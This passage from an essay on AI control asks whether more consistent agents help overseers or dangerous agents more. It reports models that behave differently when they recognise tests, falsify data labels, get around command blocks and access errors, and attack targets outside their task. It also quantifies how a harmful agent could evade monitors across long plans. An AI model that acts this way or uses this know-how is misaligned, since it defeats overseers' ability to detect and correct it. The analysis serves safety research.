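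The length of the harmful plan also matters. Suppose an erratic agent has a 0.5 percent chance of making such a revealing mistake at each step, and a steady one has a 0.01 percent chance. If the harm takes one step, the erratic agent reveals itself only once in 200 attempts. Over 200 steps, it does so 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the steady agent. The critic is right about long plans that take an agent into places where it has no legitimate work, provided someone investigates its mistakes in time.

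Erratic behaviour hides dangerous acts more than it exposes them when the harm takes only a few steps and harmless agents often do something similar. Deleting a database, for example, can take a single command, and agents are known to do it by accident sometimes. Investigators are also more likely to miss a dangerous act if they examine each incident separately or can't rerun the task to see whether the agent repeats it.

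Errors by harmless agents make it easier to explain a dangerous act as an accident, while errors by a dangerous agent may reveal it. Overseers would do best if only dangerous agents were erratic, but they don't know which agents are dangerous, and the agents often share the same model and harness. An engineer who makes all of them steadier will remove some of the revealing mistakes along with the innocent explanations. Engineers can limit this loss by focusing on preventing mistakes that resemble serious harm, such as accidental deletions and attempts to use the wrong password. If harmless agents stop making these mistakes, each remaining case is stronger evidence of a dangerous agent, even if the agents still vary in how they search for files or word their reports.

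## Whether consistency also helps a dangerous agent

A more consistent agent makes fewer mistakes that could expose a harmful plan, and it finishes more of what it starts. Premise 5 is that overseers still gain more from consistency than a dangerous agent does. Critics can object that long plans need consistency to succeed, that an agent that behaves consistently in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and that people give reliable agents more freedom and check them less.

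### Random errors and long plans

Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory is based partly on a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues report that the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group ranked as more intelligent.

The survey measured people's impressions, which critics suggested could mislead in several ways. A thermostat seems coherent because it does only one thing. An organisation may become well known because its people are clever or because they work well together, so the two qualities could look inversely related among famous organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

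In replies to critics in 2026, Sohl-Dickstein defended a narrower claim. He agreed that developers are working hard to make models fail less often, but said they make little effort to control whether the remaining failures are random or systematic. He thinks random failures are much better, because copies of a model are then less likely to all pursue the same unintended goal, or to pursue it for long. He made an exception for models whose training directly rewards the wrong goal.

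Whether random failures are safer than consistent ones depends on how many copies of an agent must fail to cause the harm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies fail each day and hardly ever more than 25. If all the copies fail in the same situation, which arises on one day in 100, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 fail at once. Harm that requires hundreds of copies to act together can happen only in the second case. Harm that requires a single copy, such as leaking a password, happens almost every day in the first case and on one day in 100 in the second.

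The critics' main answer was that a system can do great harm even if its errors are mostly random. They pointed out that people are often muddled and self-defeating, yet have changed their surroundings far more than any other animal. One critic argued that an AI system would need only a human level of coherence to overpower people. The critics also argued that developers select for coherence along with intelligence, because an agent that can't stick to a task will lose out to one that can, in the market and possibly during training.

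METR's earlier assessment of agents' unauthorised operations suggests that mistakes currently prevent some harm. But this protection weakens if an agent can try repeatedly. The error-prone agent in the earlier hundred-step example completes its plan only about 6 times in 1,000. If it can try 1,000 times without anyone noticing the failures, it has a 99.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

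An agent can also correct its own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues note that variation usually builds up over a run unless something corrects it. If the agent in this example corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, the chance of a ruinous mistake would fall from 5 to 0.5 percent per step, and it would complete the plan 61 percent of the time. Its runs could still look very different from one another, so erratic behaviour does not prove that an agent will fail.

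Premise 5 also depends on how much consistency helps the monitor. Suppose engineers reduce the chance of a ruinous mistake from 5 to 0.1 percent per step, and the monitor catches 20 percent of the erratic agent's harmful steps. The erratic agent gets through a harmful step without a ruinous mistake or an alarm 76 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.80). The steady agent gets through less often than that if the monitor catches more than about 24 percent of its harmful steps. In the earlier example with suspicion scores, halving the spread of the scores raised the catch rate from 20 to 75 percent, far above this threshold.

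This calculation assumes that the monitor can recognise a harmful step and that its chances of catching one are independent from step to step. If every step of the plan looks like ordinary work, the monitor will catch almost nothing from either agent, and consistency will help the agent but not the monitor. The first objection is therefore strongest for long plans made of harmless-looking steps.

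Random failures might also be evidence about an agent's goals. One participant in the 2026 debate argued that a capable model with a settled wrong goal would usually fail in the same way each time, so scattered failures suggest that it has no such goal. A critic replied that a model hiding its goal could look friendly and error-prone while researchers were measuring it. If so, overseers can't determine whether a model has a wrong goal by studying its errors in tests.

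### Steady behaviour in tests

An agent with the wrong goal can pass a consistency test without hiding anything. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user intended. Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent to get the best price, but the training rewards it for finishing quickly. The agent learns to choose the first supplier on the list every time. Its tool calls, running time and spending hardly vary, so it appears very consistent. A monitor that used this behavior as its baseline would raise an alarm only if the agent started comparing prices, as the company intended.

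Hägele and colleagues worry about this kind of error in more capable models. They divide bias into how far a model's average behaviour departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. As models improve, the first part and the variance may approach zero. The model would then do exactly what its training rewarded, even where that differed from what the developers intended.

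A second problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of US models within a few months.

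An agent that can tell tests from real use could behave well in every test and badly in every real run, yet be perfectly consistent within each setting. If overseers calculate a limit on its misbehaviour from tests, they therefore can't assume that the limit holds in real use.

This problem has already affected safety assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three days of tests by Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at a very high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo said that, given these rates and the short testing period, the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about whether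 Astra was aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case of an outside evaluator declining to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of six open models. Each model's best probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, with a score above 0.7. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the probes' scores on particular prompts had little relation to what the models wrote in response. TheZvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar finding by Anthropic. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested it could often still recognise them.

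A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic found that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Some newer results point to larger effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models in an added line that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the added line on a single task, and called the result very tentative.

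Anthropic's figures for the related model Mythos 5.2 don't show how much evaluation awareness affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema found little or no information on whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

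Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

This may be because the models misunderstood the test. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because ignoring the warning then seemed like the right answer. The researchers caution that the tests matched real cases only approximately. Still, the result means that overseers can't assume models always do better in tests than in real cases.

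The best reply to the second objection is that an erratic agent may recognise tests too. Leaving it erratic doesn't stop it from behaving differently in real use, and makes the difference harder to measure. If an agent respects warnings in 46 percent of tests and 56 percent of real cases, overseers need about 390 cases of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a more consistent agent, with rates of 88 and 98 percent, they need only about 100 of each.

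This reply supports consistency only if overseers also collect evidence from real use. They also need the agent to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude, but that isn't evidence that Claude complies.

OpenAI tried to get closer to real conditions by having Astra and Sol each take the next turn in 54,218 past internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 serious misbehaviour flags and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This suggests that those cases don't explain Astra's better result, although it could be explained by Astra suspecting a test without mentioning it.

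### More freedom and fewer checks

Even if consistency makes each run safer, people may respond by using the agent more and checking it less. Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a month and checks 80 percent of its work. If the agent fails seriously in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, it causes 100 serious failures a month, and 20 of them go unchecked. Engineers then reduce the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, and the company responds by giving the agent a million tasks a month and checking only 10 percent of them. The agent still causes 100 serious failures a month, but now 90 go unchecked.

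Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. If agents became more reliable, many of these people would presumably give them more work.

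The evidence that people would also check less is indirect. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all of its permission requests, and Anthropic's paid testers grew less careful as their sessions went on. These findings suggest that people check poorly when almost every request is harmless, as would be the case with a more reliable agent. But neither finding comes from comparing how the same people check a less reliable and a more reliable agent.

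OpenAI's release of Astra is evidence on both sides. The company found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to. OpenAI released Astra partly because it respected restrictions more often in alignment tests, so good behaviour in tests helped to justify releasing a model that is harder to monitor. But OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, so in this case better behaviour did not lead to less checking.

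People also deploy unreliable agents, so leaving agents erratic wouldn't prevent the problem. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person could review the results. They argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. They would treat a good reliability score as necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

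Overseers can also decide how much to check based on the harm an agent could do, rather than on its recent record. In the example above, checking 80 percent of the million tasks would have kept the number of unchecked failures at 20, but overseers would have had to check ten times as many tasks. A company under commercial pressure may not be willing to check that many. The third objection therefore concerns what people do with a reliable agent, and engineers can't answer it by improving the agent.

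### Which kinds of predictability overseers can get separately

Premise 5 would be easier to defend if engineers could make AI systems predictable in ways that help overseers but not a dangerous agent. The table compares five kinds of predictability and shows which parts of the comparison rest on evidence and which on argument.

| Kind of predictability | What overseers gain | What a dangerous agent gains | Basis for the comparison |
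|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier monitors | Catch rates that hold throughout long sessions | No new abilities, but any fixed blind spot remains | Evidence for overseers' gain; argument about the agent |
| Better calibration | Warnings about which results to check | A better idea of which plans will work | Evidence that calibration has improved; argument about both gains |
| Stopping at refusals | Restrictions that work, and fewer harmless retries | Little, unless it stops only when watched | Evidence from tests; argument about real use |
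| Exact replay | Better evidence about causes and about which model ran | Almost nothing | Evidence that replay works; argument about the agent |
| Longer dependable task completion | Narrower baselines and fewer false alarms | The ability to finish long plans | Mostly argument, with some evidence that unreliability now limits agents |

Steadier monitors and exact replay are the easiest forms of consistency to provide without making the agent better at its work, because the monitor is a separate program and replay works from a record of the run.

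There is some evidence that developers can also improve calibration separately from consistency. Calibration and rule-following improved much more than consistency did in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for them. But calibration helps overseers only if the agent reports its confidence honestly. A dangerous agent could hide its doubts and use them to decide which plans to attempt. Overseers would be safer using stated confidence to select extra cases for review than to exempt cases from it.

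Consistently stopping at refusals is more useful to overseers than to a dangerous agent. OpenAI tested for this behavior with Auto-review, a second model that can block a coding agent's commands. After a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, and Astra never did. When the restriction came from the working environment instead, such as an access error, Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI created both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

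Astra is also the more capable of the two models, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more attempts to get around restrictions. But restrictions may need to be explicit. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in simulated environments where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

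If harmless agents reliably stop when refused, a retry also becomes stronger evidence of danger. In the earlier Medicare example, if the share of harmless runs with a second attempt fell from 5 to 0.5 percent and every run leading to a break-in still included one, the likelihood ratio would rise from 20 to 200. An agent that stopped only when it recognised a test would undermine this benefit, so overseers also need to measure how agents respond to refusals in real use.

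Dependability on long tasks is the kind of consistency whose legitimate and harmful uses are hardest to separate, because an agent needs the same ability to finish a month of legitimate work as to carry out a month-long harmful plan. Customers want this kind most, so developers are likely to provide it whether or not it helps oversight. Premise 5 holds for this kind only if monitors improve enough to offset a dangerous agent's greater chance of success. If developers make agents dependable on longer tasks while monitors still can't recognise a harmful step, a dangerous agent will benefit before oversight does.
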